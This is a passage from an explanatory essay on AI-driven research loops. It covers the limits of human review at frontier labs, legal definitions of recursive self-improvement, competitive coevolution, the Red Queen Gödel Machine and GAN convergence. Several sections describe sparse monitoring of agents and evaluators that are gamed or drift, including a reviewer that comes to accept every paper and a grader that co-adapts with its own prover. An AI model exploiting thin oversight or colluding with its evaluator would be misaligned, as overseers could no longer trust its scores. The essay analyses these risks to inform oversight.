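
Both measures put a company at a disadvantage if its competitors don't adopt them. Anthropic similarly argues that a pause by one laboratory would change who is in front but achieve little else. A joint limit would require companies in several countries to agree on the conditions and check that the others were keeping to them. Training runs are much easier to hide than missile silos, and a company that secretly continued could take the lead.

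The easiest option is to have a person approve or reject each release. If they always approve, the review only delays the next cycle. A month-long review limits the cycle to at most once a month, but capability can still compound from one release to the next.

There is a good case that human review is enough at present. People have to approve the large training run that a new frontier model needs, and they also decide which research to pursue. None of the work that Anthropic measured in August was fully autonomous. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with Anthropic that catastrophic risks from its models of 15 July were low.

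The human share of the work also limits how much AI can speed up the whole process. If choosing directions takes 5 per cent of the total effort and AI does the other 95 per cent instantly, the process becomes at most twenty times as fast, a result known as Amdahl's law. Anthropic argues that acceleration would compound even if Claude never learnt to choose good research problems. With a fixed human share, however, the speed-up would eventually level off. This limit is high, and it would rise if models took over some of the choosing.

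Review at public release may come too late to stop an improved model from becoming the next researcher. Anthropic's chart of code output marks the date when staff got access to Mythos Preview separately from its release, and staff could use the model for research from the earlier date. Mowshowitz notes that adding recent internal models raised the estimated speed-up from about 1.7 to 1.9. To keep a new model out of the research loop, a person has to decide before staff start using it for research.

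People also see only a small part of what they are meant to supervise. Human code review has already become a bottleneck at Anthropic. According to IT之家, automated monitoring of the company's agents flags about 100,000 conversation records a week for further checks, and only the 50 or so highest-priority records, about one in 2,000, reach a human reviewer. Whoever approves the next model therefore relies heavily on what current models have found.

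The companies' own reports have not always given reviewers a clear picture either. METR (2026) found in May that Anthropic's February risk report did not adequately support its conclusion, partly because it relied on a small and imprecise staff survey. In the public version of its August report, Anthropic wrote that AI was making its research much faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, compares this with the private version, in which the company found it plausible that the factor exceeded 2. METR calculated a speed-up of 1.97 from one indicator in the private version.

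METR's reviewers think the July models may already have crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. A regulator with only the public report would have had little reason to suspect this. Anthropic now plans to give outside evaluators from several organisations access comparable to its own risk staff's. That would make human review more reliable, provided someone can also act on what the evaluators find.

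### Definitions that depend on "self"

Depending on its wording, a rule against recursive self-improvement could fail to cover succession, because no model in the series has to change itself. Anthropic alone has used three different tests. One is in Favaro and Clark's essay, and Chan and Huamani quote another from a September essay by chief executive Dario Amodei. Cotra describes the third, from the July version of the company's Responsible Scaling Policy, its rules for handling more dangerous models.

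| Test | What has to happen | Does it cover an AI that improves only another AI? |
|---|---|---|
| Favaro and Clark, June | An AI system designs and develops "its own successor" with full autonomy | Only if the other AI is its successor |
| Amodei, September | AI gets better at building "the next generation of AI" | Yes |
| Scaling policy, July | Progress is at least twice as fast as before AI contributed much, plausibly because of AI | Yes, if it speeds up progress enough |

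The word "successor" means the definition covers succession, in which one system builds a different system to follow it. But if Claude developed OpenAI's next model and OpenAI's model developed the next Claude, neither would have built its own successor, though each would benefit from its own work one step later. The definition also requires full autonomy, which is stricter than the growth model suggests. Gains from a return path can compound while people still do part of the work, so a loop might run away before it met this definition.

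Amodei's definition avoids both problems but sets no threshold. It arguably includes AlphaEvolve's 1 per cent saving in Gemini's training time, so it is of little use as a warning.

The scaling policy's test depends on how fast progress is and what causes it, not on which system improves which. Anthropic told investors that it "may imminently meet" this threshold, and Cotra thinks it already has. The test could miss a loop that compounds slowly, and a single jump in speed could trigger the test without any compounding.

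OpenAI's goal is an automated researcher that works under human supervision and makes "iterative improvements" possible. OpenAI adds that rapid recursive self-improvement is not necessarily something to pursue, and that the decision depends on preserving human control and on democratic choice. An automated researcher that improved only other models would fit this goal just as well as one that improved itself.

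Lawmakers also have to decide what counts as AI-driven self-improvement. The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act dates from September 2026, and Representative Greg Casar has put forward a narrower proposal on recursive self-improvement. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) lists this definition among the questions that regulation raises. The definition would determine whether a ban covers an AI that improves only another AI.

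A ban on systems that modify themselves would still allow a model to develop a successor that becomes the next researcher. A ban on AI that develops its own successor would cover the ordinary series of releases, but companies could dispute whether a model with a new name, architecture or owner is a successor. A ban on AI that builds better AI would cover all these cases, but it would also cover Klarna's use of AlphaEvolve, where the improved model does not feed back into the system that improved it.

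A narrower rule could apply only when the improved system, or something derived from it, later takes part in AI development. This would cover the exchange between Claude and OpenAI's model but not Klarna. To enforce it, an inspector would need records of which models had worked on which others over several releases.

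## Coevolution: progress, cycling and stalling in populations that test each other

Premise 4 relies on an evaluator that stays the same while the target changes. But once every candidate passes a fixed test, the score no longer separates better candidates from worse ones, and the loop can't select for further improvement. One way to avoid this is to let the test improve too.

Researchers in evolutionary computing, who breed designs and programs by mutation and selection, have experimented with separate proposers and evaluators since 1990 under the name competitive coevolution. Two populations evolve side by side, and each serves as the other's test. Neither has write access to the other, but they still form a feedback loop, because better solutions lead to harder tests and harder tests lead to better solutions.

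### Sorting networks and their parasites

*A review of landmark articles in the field of co-evolutionary computing* (Casas, 2015) credits the idea to *Co-Evolving Parasites Improve Simulated Evolution as an Optimization Procedure* (Hillis, 1990). Hillis wanted to find short sorting networks, which put a list in order through a fixed sequence of steps. Each step compares the numbers in two set positions and swaps them if they are in the wrong order. For lists of 16 numbers, people had cut the best known length from 65 steps in 1962 to 60 in 1969. During that time, experts had twice thought that the current record could not be beaten.

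Hillis first bred sorting networks against a fixed standard. A parallel computer held 65,536 of them on a grid, tested each on a random sample of lists, removed the worse half, and recombined and mutated the rest. All the networks began with the 32 steps that most of the best known designs share. After up to 5,000 generations, the best had 65 steps. The population tended to settle on a few decent designs that had to get worse before they could get better. The random lists also became too easy, because after a few generations nearly every working network could sort most of them.

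Hillis then added a second population, the parasites. Each parasite was a set of 10 to 20 lists, and it scored a point for every list that the network at its grid position failed to sort. If many networks shared a weakness, the parasites that exploited it multiplied, and networks without the weakness gained an advantage. The best network now had 61 steps, one more than the record. Runs with fixed tests tended to get stuck after a few hundred generations, while runs with parasites kept changing for tens of thousands.

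The evidence is thin by modern standards. Casas complains that Hillis gives no proper performance measurements, and the runs with parasites could also continue for longer because each generation needed fewer tests. But 65,536 tests are enough to check whether a 16-input network works, because a network that sorts every list of zeros and ones sorts every list. The parasites changed which lists the networks were tested on but not what counted as correctly sorted, so Hillis's system had an anchor.

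### Two kinds of fitness

Hillis could measure performance directly by counting steps and checking lists. In many problems, such as playing a game, the only score comes from results against opponents. Richter (2018), in *Coevolutionary intransitivity in games*, calls this score subjective fitness, because it depends on which opponents an individual meets and when. Objective fitness is ability measured independently of the current opponents.

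In the simplest example, each individual is a number and the higher number wins. Suppose that at each stage the hosts all have the same number as each other, and so do the parasites.

| Stage | Hosts | Parasites | Contests the hosts win |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40 | 30 | 100% |
| Middle | 60 | 70 | 0% |
| Late | 50 | 45 | 100% |

Between the early and middle stages, the hosts improve by half but go from winning every contest to losing every one. Then they get worse but win again. Anyone who saw only the last column would wrongly conclude that the hosts got worse and then improved.

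A steady win rate is just as ambiguous, since both sides may be improving together or neither may be improving. Biologists call the first case the Red Queen effect. Simione and Nolfi (2019), in *Long-Term Progress and Behavior Complexification in Competitive Co-Evolution*, therefore distinguish three kinds of progress. Local progress means improving against current opponents, historical progress means improving against earlier ones, and global progress also covers opponents the individual has never met.

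Global progress is the hardest to measure because nobody can play every possible opponent. Richter suggests approximations such as average performance over many opponents or a rating like Elo in chess.

### How coevolution breaks down

Coevolution can stop working because one side becomes too strong, a failure called disengagement. *Substitution of the Fittest* (Alcaraz-Herrera and Cartlidge, 2021) demonstrates this with two populations of 100-digit strings, where the string with more ones wins. Both populations start with all zeros. When random mutation favours neither ones nor zeros, competition drives both populations to 100 ones.

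They then made the game easier for the parasites. A mutated digit became a one 75 per cent of the time in parasites and 25 per cent of the time in hosts. Both populations climbed to about 50 ones in 150 generations, and then every parasite could beat every host. All hosts now scored zero and all parasites scored one, so selection could no longer favour some members of a population over others. With the rules unchanged, mutation alone then moved the parasites to about 75 ones and the hosts back to about 25, which erased half of the hosts' gains.

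Cycling happens while both sides are still competing closely. Simione and Nolfi describe a cycle of four strategies in which every switch is an improvement against the current opponent. Predators use strategy A, which works against the prey's strategy B. The prey switch to C, which works against A, so the predators switch to D, which works against C. But B works against D, so the prey go back to B, and the predators then go back to A.

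Watson and Pollack reduced this problem to a simple number game in *Coevolutionary Dynamics in a Minimal Substrate* (2001). Each player is a pair of numbers. Two players are compared in the position where their numbers are closer, and the player with the higher number there wins (rule as stated by Funes and Pujals in *Dynamic Properties of Minimal Algorithms for Coevolution*). The following three players beat one another in a cycle.

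| Contest | Difference in first number | Difference in second number | Deciding comparison | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1,6) against (4,5) | 3 | 1 | 6 against 5 | (1,6) |
| (4,5) against (2,4) | 2 | 1 | 5 against 4 | (4,5) |
| (2,4) against (1,6) | 1 | 2 | 2 against 1 | (2,4) |

A search that always replaces the current player with one that beats it could go from (2,4) to (4,5), then to (1,6) and back to (2,4). If the sum of the two numbers measures objective fitness, fitness rises from 6 to 9, then falls to 7 and back to 6, even though each new player beat the one it replaced.

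A search can make steady progress even in a game that contains circles. Funes and Pujals analysed a search that makes small random changes to a single player and keeps each change that beats the previous version. In the number game, half of the winning changes lower the sum, but the other half raise it by more. If changes of up to one unit in any direction are equally likely, each win adds about 0.12 on average to each of the two numbers.

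When the winning changes in a game exactly balance, which Funes and Pujals note is very unusual, the same search wanders at random. They prove that larger populations do not help in three-sector games of this kind. A third kind of game is worse, because the average winning change leads the search towards players that lose to their own ancestors. So knowing that a game contains circles is not enough to predict how a search will behave in it.

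The number game also shows how overspecialisation can happen. Against the opponent (5,9), a player at (4,6) loses, because the first numbers are closer and 4 is less than 5. A player at (6,2) wins. If the opponents always match a player most closely in the first number, its second number can fall a long way without making it lose any contests. The player then does well in the part of the problem its opponents test and badly elsewhere.

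Forgetting is the loss of an ability that a population once had. If prey stop turning sharply, predators that can't follow a sharp turn score as well as those that can, so selection doesn't stop mutations that damage the skill from spreading. When sharp turns return, the predators have to evolve the skill again, which helps keep cycles going.

Finally, a pair of populations can keep reusing a small set of strategies that never get much better, which can still look like lively competition. Gomes, Mariano and Christensen (2014) call this a mediocre stable state in *Novelty Search in Competitive Coevolution*. They evolved simulated predators and prey 30 times. In 23 runs, the predators typically settled on driving forward at full speed until they saw the prey and then chasing it. Only one run explored two other approaches, including waiting by a wall for the prey to pass, although these worked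 about as well.

### Archives and other remedies

The oldest remedy for forgetting and cycling is the hall of fame, which Rosin and Belew introduced in 1997. The system saves the best individual of every generation and tests new individuals against these old champions as well as current opponents. In the number game, a hall of fame containing (4,5) would expose the return to (2,4), because (2,4) loses to (4,5).

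But as the hall of fame grows, past opponents make up more of the test. Simione and Nolfi recount an earlier experiment in which robots trained against all past champions kept getting better at beating them, but ended up less effective than robots trained without a hall of fame. Gomes and colleagues also used a hall of fame in the runs that settled on one kind of predator.

Rosin and Belew also changed how points are awarded, using a method called fitness sharing. Each parasite is worth a fixed number of points, which the hosts that beat it split equally. If 50 hosts beat a parasite, each gets a fiftieth of the points, but if only one does, it gets them all. Hosts with rare skills therefore survive even if they win few contests.

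Pareto selection goes further: instead of adding up the results, it treats each opponent as a separate test. It discards a player only if another does at least as well against every opponent and better against at least one. It would keep all three players in the circle, since each can beat one that neither of the others can. Some archives use the same rule to decide which old individuals to store. With many opponents, however, the rule discards very few players, because most do better than any given rival on at least one test.

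Casas reviews a poker experiment by Noble and Watson that used Pareto selection. This method beat an ordinary evolutionary search, but the players were not remarkably good. Noble and Watson also included several fixed strategies they had written themselves, to check whether the population was really improving.

Disengagement needs a different remedy, because old opponents do not help if the current ones are already unbeatable. One approach is to stop rewarding parasites for winning everything. If *x* is the share of contests that a parasite wins, the "reduced virulence" rule gives it a fitness of

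2*x*/*v* − *x*²/*v*²

where *v* is a setting between 0.5 and 1. At *v* = 1, more wins always mean higher fitness. At *v* = 0.5, a parasite that wins half its contests gets the maximum of 1, and one that wins them all gets 0. The most successful parasites are then those that some hosts can beat, so the hosts still have something to gain by improving.

Alcaraz-Herrera and Cartlidge compared a version that adjusts *v* automatically with their own method, which holds back the leading population and helps the trailing one. They tested 50 settings for how strongly mutation favoured each side. Their method kept the populations engaged in every run at 38 of these settings, compared with 12 for the older method. Populations must stay engaged to make progress, but the two methods found perfect hosts about equally often, so the extra engagement did not lead to better solutions in this comparison.

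### Robots that kept improving

Simione and Nolfi tested whether coevolution can make progress over a very long run. They evolved the neural networks that control simulated predator and prey robots for 150,000 generations and repeated the experiment five times. Predators scored higher for catching prey quickly, and prey scored higher for staying free.

Their main method resembles the use of held-out tasks in research loops. Ten robots from one population evolve for 100 generations against ten opponents chosen to be strong and varied. The evolved robots and the existing population of 80 then face all 80 opponents, and the best 80 robots survive. A robot that has learnt a trick against its ten training opponents but does badly against the other 70 is likely to be eliminated.

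Plain coevolution, in which every robot always faced every opponent, produced no long-term historical or global progress, while the filtered method produced both. For example, predators from generation 80,000 did significantly better against the final prey than predators from generation 30,000. Final predators scored about 0.6 against prey from generation 10,000 but only 0.25 against prey of their own time. Over the run, the predators' score against current prey fell even though they were becoming better hunters.

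This is strong evidence that coevolution need not cycle, but it is not evidence that progress compounds. Against the final prey, predators from generation 30,000 did detectably better than those from 20,000 generations earlier. The most recent predators that did detectably worse than generation 80,000 came from 50,000 generations before it, and for generation 140,000 the gap was 110,000 generations. This suggests progress slowed, although the score's maximum of 1 would also make later gains harder to detect.

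### A free lunch

David Wolpert and William Macready's "no free lunch" theorem of 1997 concerns ordinary search, where a method tries solutions one at a time and is judged by the best one it finds. Averaged over every possible problem, all methods that never repeat a try do equally well. In *Coevolutionary Free Lunches* (2005), Wolpert and Macready showed that some methods do better than others on average when players compete to produce a champion, judged by its result against its most dangerous opponent.

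For example, suppose there are three candidates and two possible opponents, every pattern of wins and losses is equally likely, and a champion has value only if it beats both opponents. The search may run two games before selecting a champion.

One method plays both games with the first candidate. That candidate wins both with probability 1/4. Otherwise the method picks an untested candidate, which also has a 1/4 chance of being good. The total is

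1/4 + 3/4 × 1/4 = 7/16

A better method drops a candidate as soon as it loses and uses the second game on the next one. The chance of ending with a good champion is 5/8 if the first game is a win and 3/8 if it is a loss, which averages to 1/2, or 8/16. This method does better than the first when averaged over all possible problems because it never uses a game on a candidate whose worst result is already known.

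Some ways of choosing contests are better than others in general. The "free lunch" is only a saving in tests. The theorem does not imply that coevolution will keep improving, avoid cycles or suit a particular problem. Guarantees of success exist only for special cases. Benford and Lehre prove that one algorithm has a high probability of finding an optimal strategy for a game called Reciprocal LeadingOnes, but they add that theory still gives limited insight into how to avoid coevolution's failures.

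### The Red Queen Gödel Machine

*The Red Queen Gödel Machine* (Iacob, Jovanović and colleagues, 2026) brings coevolution into automated AI research. Its system, which first appeared in June, builds on the Darwin Gödel Machine and *Hyperagents* but lets the evaluator evolve along with the agents it scores. Each entry in the system's archive is a code workspace containing a task agent (such as a paper writer), an evaluator (such as a reviewer) and a meta agent that edits all three. The meta agent can edit everything except the software that runs the search and records the scores.

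The search alternates between holding the standard still and raising it:

1. At the start of a period called an epoch, the system freezes one evaluator. This copy scores every task agent until the epoch ends.
2. Meanwhile, the meta agents keep editing the workspaces, which produces new evaluators. The system tests these on an anchor, such as papers that a conference has accepted or rejected, or proofs that people have graded.
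3. At the end of the epoch, a new evaluator replaces the frozen one only if it does better on the anchor. In a tie, the old one stays.
4. After a replacement, the system erases every score that depended on the old evaluator and scores old agents again when the search returns to them.

The comparison in step 3 uses a cautious estimate of accuracy, roughly the level the evaluator exceeds with 95 per cent confidence. An evaluator right on 9 of 10 examples gets an estimate of 0.64, while one right on 80 of 100 gets 0.73, so a lucky start is not enough for promotion.

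Erasing the old scores mattered, because when Iacob and colleagues kept them, a new evaluator hardly changed the ranking of the agents. Rescoring after every evaluation would take a lot of computation, but the system considers replacing the evaluator only at intervals that double in length, which limits the total rescoring to about twice the search budget.

An experiment with a fixed reviewer produced the failure that the system is meant to prevent. By the end of the search, the reviewer accepted all 75 of the writer's validation papers, although the conference data contain as many rejected papers as accepted ones. The score no longer distinguished between the writer's papers, even though the writer could not alter the reviewer, as premise 4 requires.

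### Uneven gains

The main comparison is with a similar search that keeps its evaluators frozen throughout. The table gives the best agent from each.

| Test | Frozen evaluators | Coevolving evaluators | Size of test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Papers accepted by a panel | 21.8% | 40.5% | 100 papers, four AI reviewers |
| Polyglot programming exercises | 69.9% | 71.7% | 166 tasks |
| DeepSWE software engineering | 75.0% | 82.1% | 28 tasks |
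| Average proof grade, out of 7 | 3.73 | 4.33 | 20 problems, three AI graders |
| Proofs with full marks | 45.0% | 48.3% | 20 problems, three AI graders |

Paper writing shows the largest gain. The best writer took about five times as many search tokens as the baseline, but another reached 38.8 per cent with nearly the same number as the baseline. One of the four reviewers on the panel came from the coevolving system. Without that reviewer, the averages are about 44 and 26 per cent, so the advantage does not depend on it. But no person judged the papers, so the result could partly reflect tastes that AI reviewers share.

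On Polyglot, the coevolved coder solved only three more tasks than the baseline. The efficiency gain is more convincing, since the search used 1.35 to 1.72 times fewer tokens. Iacob, Jovanović and colleagues explain in a separate account of the project that a reviewer can judge a piece of code with one query, while a full test requires the coder to work through the whole task.

The DeepSWE gain amounts to two tasks, and the reviewer probably contributed little to it. Every reviewer in the search except the last approved at least 80 per cent of the failing code and nearly all of the working code. The best coder appeared after three of the 11 replacements, while the reviewer was still this lenient. The last reviewer approved only 21 per cent of failing code, but also only 35 per cent of working code.

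Coevolution gave mixed results in proof writing. The best coevolved prover had the highest average grade, but its search used about four times the baseline's resources. A hand-designed prover earned full marks on 55 per cent of its proofs, against 48.3 per cent for the coevolved one. The coevolved prover's lead in average grade over the hand-designed one came from the grader that had evolved alongside it. With that grader left out, the coevolved prover averaged 4.03 and the hand-designed one 4.08.

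In the individual grades, the coevolved grader gave full marks to 60 per cent of its partner's proofs, compared with 40 and 45 per cent for the other two graders. All three graders gave full marks to the other provers' work at the same rate. This may be a warning that the grader and prover drifted towards a shared idea of a good proof. The grader may also have recognised correct but terse proofs that the others missed, since it agrees best with human grades on the benchmark. With 20 problems, the difference is only three or four proofs.

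Reviewers can also favour AI-written text. The reviewer from the baseline search accepted AI-written papers up to 1.91 times as often as human ones. To correct this, the coevolving system collected the AI-written papers that a replaced reviewer had accepted, much like a hall of fame, and rewarded later reviewers for rejecting them. The resulting reviewer accepted about 30 per cent of both kinds, but the correction lowered its accuracy on human papers to 80 per cent, compared with 88 for the baseline reviewer.

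### One edit, two roles

In the Polyglot run, nine in ten accepted edits changed code that the coder and reviewer shared, and on DeepSWE 83 per cent did. Making the system better at reading a model's reply, for example, could help both roles. Iacob and colleagues conclude that evolving two roles takes less than twice the work of evolving one, because a good edit tends to improve both.

This undermines the idea that separate roles amount to separate systems. The coder and reviewer had different instructions and were scored on different tasks, but they ran on the same model and mostly the same code. An edit made to improve the coder could also improve the reviewer, which would then guide the search for better coders. The strength of this effect is unknown, because the nine-in-ten figure shows only where the edits were made, not how much each role gained from them.

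Freezing the evaluator did separate it from everything that could change it during an epoch. Across epochs, the system relied on the anchor instead. Iacob and colleagues believe the system must keep some ground truth to avoid diverging, and they warn that a weak or biased anchor would let the evaluators drift. But a good anchor also keeps evaluators close to what it can already measure. Conference decisions, for instance, are an imperfect guide to which papers are good.

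### Where research loops differ

In classical coevolution, hosts and parasites change by random mutation, and a network that sorts better does not produce better mutations. Improvements therefore feed back only through the tests. In a research loop they can also feed back through the proposer, because a better target may become a better proposer, as the trained Qwen model did when it wrote better workflows. So although coevolution often stalls, this is weak evidence that research loops will.

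A parasite gains when a host fails, whereas the reviewers in the Red Queen Gödel Machine gain by agreeing with the anchor. Disengagement can still occur, but because tests are too lenient rather than because opponents are too strong. The reviewer that accepted all 75 papers left every candidate with the same score, as the unbeatable parasites did.

Cycling is less of a danger when a loop ranks candidates by a single score on fixed tasks, because if A scores higher than B and B higher than C, A must score higher than C. Cycles become possible when a judge compares candidates in pairs, as in Multi-Agent Self-Supervision, or when the evaluator changes between rounds.

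A language model can also read the records of earlier attempts and avoid repeating them, which random mutation cannot do. But each of its rounds takes far more compute. The robots' lack of progress under plain coevolution became clear over 150,000 generations, while most of the research loops with a fixed improver ran for 50 to 200 rounds. A cycle that took several hundred rounds to complete would look like steady progress in runs that short.

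## Generative adversarial networks: training against a learned judge

A generative adversarial network (GAN) also sets two systems against each other, but both improve through training instead of random mutation. One of them, the judge, learns its standard from examples. Researchers have worked out much of the mathematics of GANs, including what happens when the judge adapts to the system it scores and when it stops adapting.

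### The generator and the discriminator

Goodfellow, Pouget-Abadie and colleagues (2014), in *Generative Adversarial Nets*, wanted a network that would produce new images resembling a collection of real ones. Their generator *G* turns random numbers *z* into an image. The discriminator *D*, which acts as the judge, estimates the probability that an image is real. Both networks train on a single quantity:

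*V* = average of log *D(x)* over real images *x* + average of log(1 − *D(G(z))*) over generated images

Training changes the judge to raise *V* and the generator to lower it, which makes this a minimax game. The generator is the target and the judge is the evaluator. The proposer is only a fixed training rule that calculates how a small change in each weight would alter *V*. Goodfellow's *NIPS 2016 Tutorial* (2017) explains that each network's loss depends on the other's weights, which it cannot control.

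For a given generator, the best possible judge assigns each image a probability *p/(p+g)* of being real, where *p* is the image's probability in the real data and *g* is its probability in the generator's output. Suppose real images are half cats and half dogs, but the generator produces 90 per cent cats. The judge should then give a cat a 36 per cent chance of being real (0.5/1.4) and a dog 83 per cent (0.5/0.6), so the generator gains by producing more dogs. Goodfellow and colleagues prove that against the best judge, *V* reaches its minimum only when the generator reproduces the data distribution exactly, at which point the judge assigns every image a probability of one half.

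Neither network can change the real data, so it gives the training a fixed reference. It also limits how good the generator's images can get. If they were somehow better than the real ones, the generator would do worse, because the judge could tell them apart.

The ceiling comes from the data, not from any model used in training. In *ROAD*, Li, You and Huang (2026) started with SDXL, an image model that needs many steps to make a picture, and trained a copy to make one in a single step. They trained the copy against a judge that learnt from real images. The copy scored 11.03 and the original 19.29 on FID, a statistical distance between generated and real images, where lower is better. The two were almost equal on two measures of human preference, so the copy surpassed the original mainly in what its judge rewarded.

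The proof assumes that the judge is perfect after every change to the generator. Metz, Poole and Pfau (2016), in *Unrolled Generative Adversarial Networks*, call this ideal but infeasible, and add that the judge available in practice is often unstable. In real training, both networks improve a little at a time, and the proof does not establish whether they ever reach the ideal solution.

### A game with two numbers

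The smallest useful example comes from Mescheder, Geiger and Nowozin (2018), in *Which Training Methods for GANs do actually Converge?* The real data consists only of the number 0, and the generator always outputs a single number θ. The judge multiplies any number it receives by ψ and treats the result as evidence of a fake. In the simplest version, which Gidel, Berard and colleagues (2018) analyse in *A Variational Inequality Perspective on Generative Adversarial Networks*, the generator changes θ to lower the product θψ, and the judge changes ψ to raise it. The equilibrium is θ = ψ = 0. With a step size of 0.1, the rules are

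next θ = θ − 0.1ψ

next ψ = ψ + 0.1θ

θ starts at 1 and ψ, the judge's slope, starts at 0. Because the fakes are larger than the real number, ψ rises, which correctly pushes θ down. θ reaches 0 after about 16 steps, but ψ is then at its highest, so the generator overshoots the right answer into negative numbers. The judge has to reverse its slope to bring θ back, and θ then overshoots 0 from the other side.

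Squaring and adding the two rules shows how this ends:

(θ − 0.1ψ)² + (ψ + 0.1θ)² = 1.01(θ² + ψ²)

The squared distance from equilibrium grows by 1 per cent a step, so the distance grows by about 0.5 per cent. After 1,000 steps, the distance is about 145 times its starting value. With smaller steps, the spiral still grows, but more slowly.

If the two take turns instead, so that the judge's update uses the generator's new θ rather than the old one, θ² + ψ² − 0.1θψ stays constant. The pair circles the equilibrium about once every 63 steps without converging to it. *Near-optimal Local Convergence of Alternating Gradient Descent-Ascent for Minimax Optimization* (2021) notes that practitioners widely use this alternating method, although most of the theory concerns simultaneous updates.

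A penalty on the judge makes the game converge. If steep slopes cost the judge ψ²/2, its rule becomes

next ψ = ψ + 0.1(θ − ψ)

The distance now shrinks by an average of 4.6 per cent a step, even with simultaneous updates. The penalty works because it flattens the judge's slope as the generator approaches the right answer.

The last possibility is to freeze the judge. If ψ stays at 1, θ keeps falling by 0.1 at every step. The table compares all four arrangements. Each starts with a perfect generator (θ = 0) and a judge at ψ = 1, so the initial distance from equilibrium is 1.

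| Training method | Distance after 100 steps | Distance after 1,000 steps |
|---|---|---|
| Simultaneous updates | 1.6 | 145 |
| Alternating updates | about 1 | about 1 |
| Simultaneous updates with a penalty on the judge | 0.01 | practically 0 |
| Frozen judge | 10 | 100 |

The frozen judge fully satisfies premise 4 because the generator cannot alter it. It kept pushing the generator in the same direction, which was right only while θ was above 0. A judge frozen at ψ = −1 would have pushed the generator equally far in the opposite direction, and one frozen at 0 would have given it no guidance.

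Letting the judge adapt does not ensure safety either, as the first two rows show. The outcome depends on whether the judge's score stops pushing the generator once the generator matches the data. A frozen judge could do this if its score were θ² instead of a straight line, because the generator would then settle at 0. But to build that judge, someone would already have to know that 0 is the right answer.

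Gidel and colleagues describe another way to stop the spiral. Both players take a trial step, work out which way they would move from there, and apply that move to their original position. At the same step size, the distance to the equilibrium then shrinks by about 0.5 per cent a step, almost the same rate at which it grew before. The paper also shows that when the players take turns updating, their average position approaches the equilibrium, even though the players keep circling.

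### Which real GANs converge

Mescheder and colleagues show that even with infinitely small steps, the two numbers keep circling the equilibrium at a constant distance. Real images can cause the same problem because they occupy only a thin slice of all possible arrangements of pixels. The basic game does not flatten the judge's score in directions that lead off this slice, so the judge can push a perfect generator away from the data.

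Several popular methods, including the Wasserstein GAN and a version of it with a different gradient penalty, also fail to converge in the two-number game when the judge gets a fixed number of updates per round. Adding noise to the images makes training converge, as does penalising the judge's slope on either real or generated images. Mescheder and colleagues prove that, under certain assumptions, full-sized GANs with these slope penalties also converge if training starts close enough to an equilibrium and uses small enough steps.

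Seven years later, *The GAN is dead; long live the GAN!* (Huang, Gokaslan and colleagues, 2025) introduced R3GAN, a simplified modern GAN built around a similar local guarantee. Its experiments show that such a guarantee can be of little use in practice. Penalising the judge's slope on real images alone is enough for the proof, but training with that penalty diverged quickly with both loss functions tested. Early in training, the networks are far from equilibrium, and the judge's slope on generated images exploded. Penalising the slope on both real and generated images made training stable.

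Larger GANs can be even harder to train. In *Scalable GANs with Transformers*, Hyun, Lee and Heo (2025) found that simply enlarging the networks often made training diverge, so they had to lower the learning rate in proportion to the networks' width. With this and other changes, their largest model reached an FID of 2.18 on a standard set of images, compared with 3.43 for the best earlier one-step diffusion-type model in their comparison. GANs can therefore work well at scale, but the people who train them have to keep the generator and discriminator in balance.

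### Mode collapse

Even when training is stable, the generator can end up producing only a few kinds of image. This is called mode collapse. A mode is a cluster of similar examples in the data, such as pictures of cats. Goodfellow and colleagues warned in 2014 that this could happen if the generator trained too long without an update to the judge. Against a fixed judge, the generator does best by repeating whichever image scores highest. If the judge then learns to reject that image, the generator can switch to another, much as coevolving populations can cycle through strategies.

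Huang and colleagues give another explanation that does not depend on a slow judge. The original game only requires the judge to separate real images from generated ones. If a single boundary separates them, the generator can get all its images past the judge by moving them to the same place just across that boundary. R3GAN's loss instead compares each generated image with a real one. This in effect creates a boundary near every real image, so the loss still penalizes a generator that ignores part of the data.

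The test images each combined three handwritten digits, giving 1,000 possible combinations. With both slope penalties, a network trained on the original loss produced 693 of the combinations, and one trained on the paired loss produced all 1,000. DCGAN, a design from 2015, had produced 99, and the later StyleGAN2 had produced 940. R3GAN also beat StyleGAN2 on pictures of faces, with an FID of 2.75 against 3.78. By another measure, though, its output was often slightly less varied than that of diffusion models, which turn noise into images step by step.

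*One Pass Is Not Enough* (2026) still describes mode collapse as the central concern with adversarial training. *Pairing Regularization for Mitigating Many-to-One Collapse in GANs* (2026) adds that a generator can cover every mode and still lack variety within each one. For example, it might draw all ten digits but always in the same handwriting, and a test that checked only whether all ten digits appeared would miss this.

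### The limits of the judge's capacity

A better training method cannot remove faults that the judge is unable to detect. Arora, Ge and colleagues (2017), in *Generalization and Equilibrium in Generative Adversarial Nets (GANs)*, prove a limit that depends on the judge's size. Suppose the judge has *p* parameters, and a gap of less than ε between its average scores for real and generated images counts as a pass. A generator then needs only about

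*p*/ε²

different images to pass, leaving out constants and logarithms. With 25 million parameters, roughly the size of the judge in Huang and colleagues' design experiments, and ε at 0.1, this comes to 2.5 billion images. That is a great many, but the generator could have memorised all of them and never produce anything else. The formula gives a number that is certain to be enough, so a generator may also get away with far fewer.

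Giving the judge more real images does not help, because its capacity is the limit. A larger judge can detect more, but it also needs more data to avoid overfitting. The set of possible judges has to be rich enough to tell distributions apart and small enough to generalise from limited data, a tradeoff described in *On the Discrimination-Generalization Tradeoff in GANs* (2017).

An outside test can reveal some of what the judge misses. Arora and Zhang (2017), in *Do GANs actually learn the distribution?*, base one on the birthday paradox, in which a group of 23 people has an even chance of including two with the same birthday. If batches of 500 generated images often contain duplicates, the generator can probably produce only about 500², or 250,000, different images. This estimate is too low if the generator produces a few images very often and many others rarely, though such uneven output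 also lacks variety.

The ROAD experiments show that a judge's scores alone can also be misleading. ROAD's judge receives image features in a random mixture. When the mixture stayed the same throughout training, the images improved quickly and then got worse, but the judge still separated real from generated images by a wide margin. Li and colleagues then swapped in a new mixture without retraining the judge, and the margin fell from about 5.0 to about 0. The judge had learnt to separate the images only in the original mixture. Drawing a new mixture every 5,000 steps prevented the late decline and improved the best FID from 14.54 to 12.08.

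### From images to research loops

GANs usually rely on gradients, which show how to change each pixel, whereas an agent's harness in a research loop gets only a score. This difference matters less than it seems to, because a generator can also be trained using only the judge's score. Chi, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Black-Box On-Policy Distillation of Large Language Models*, trained small language models to imitate GPT-5-Chat from its written answers alone. A judge learnt to score GPT-5-Chat's answers above the small model's, and the small model trained by reinforcement learning, with the judge's score as its reward.

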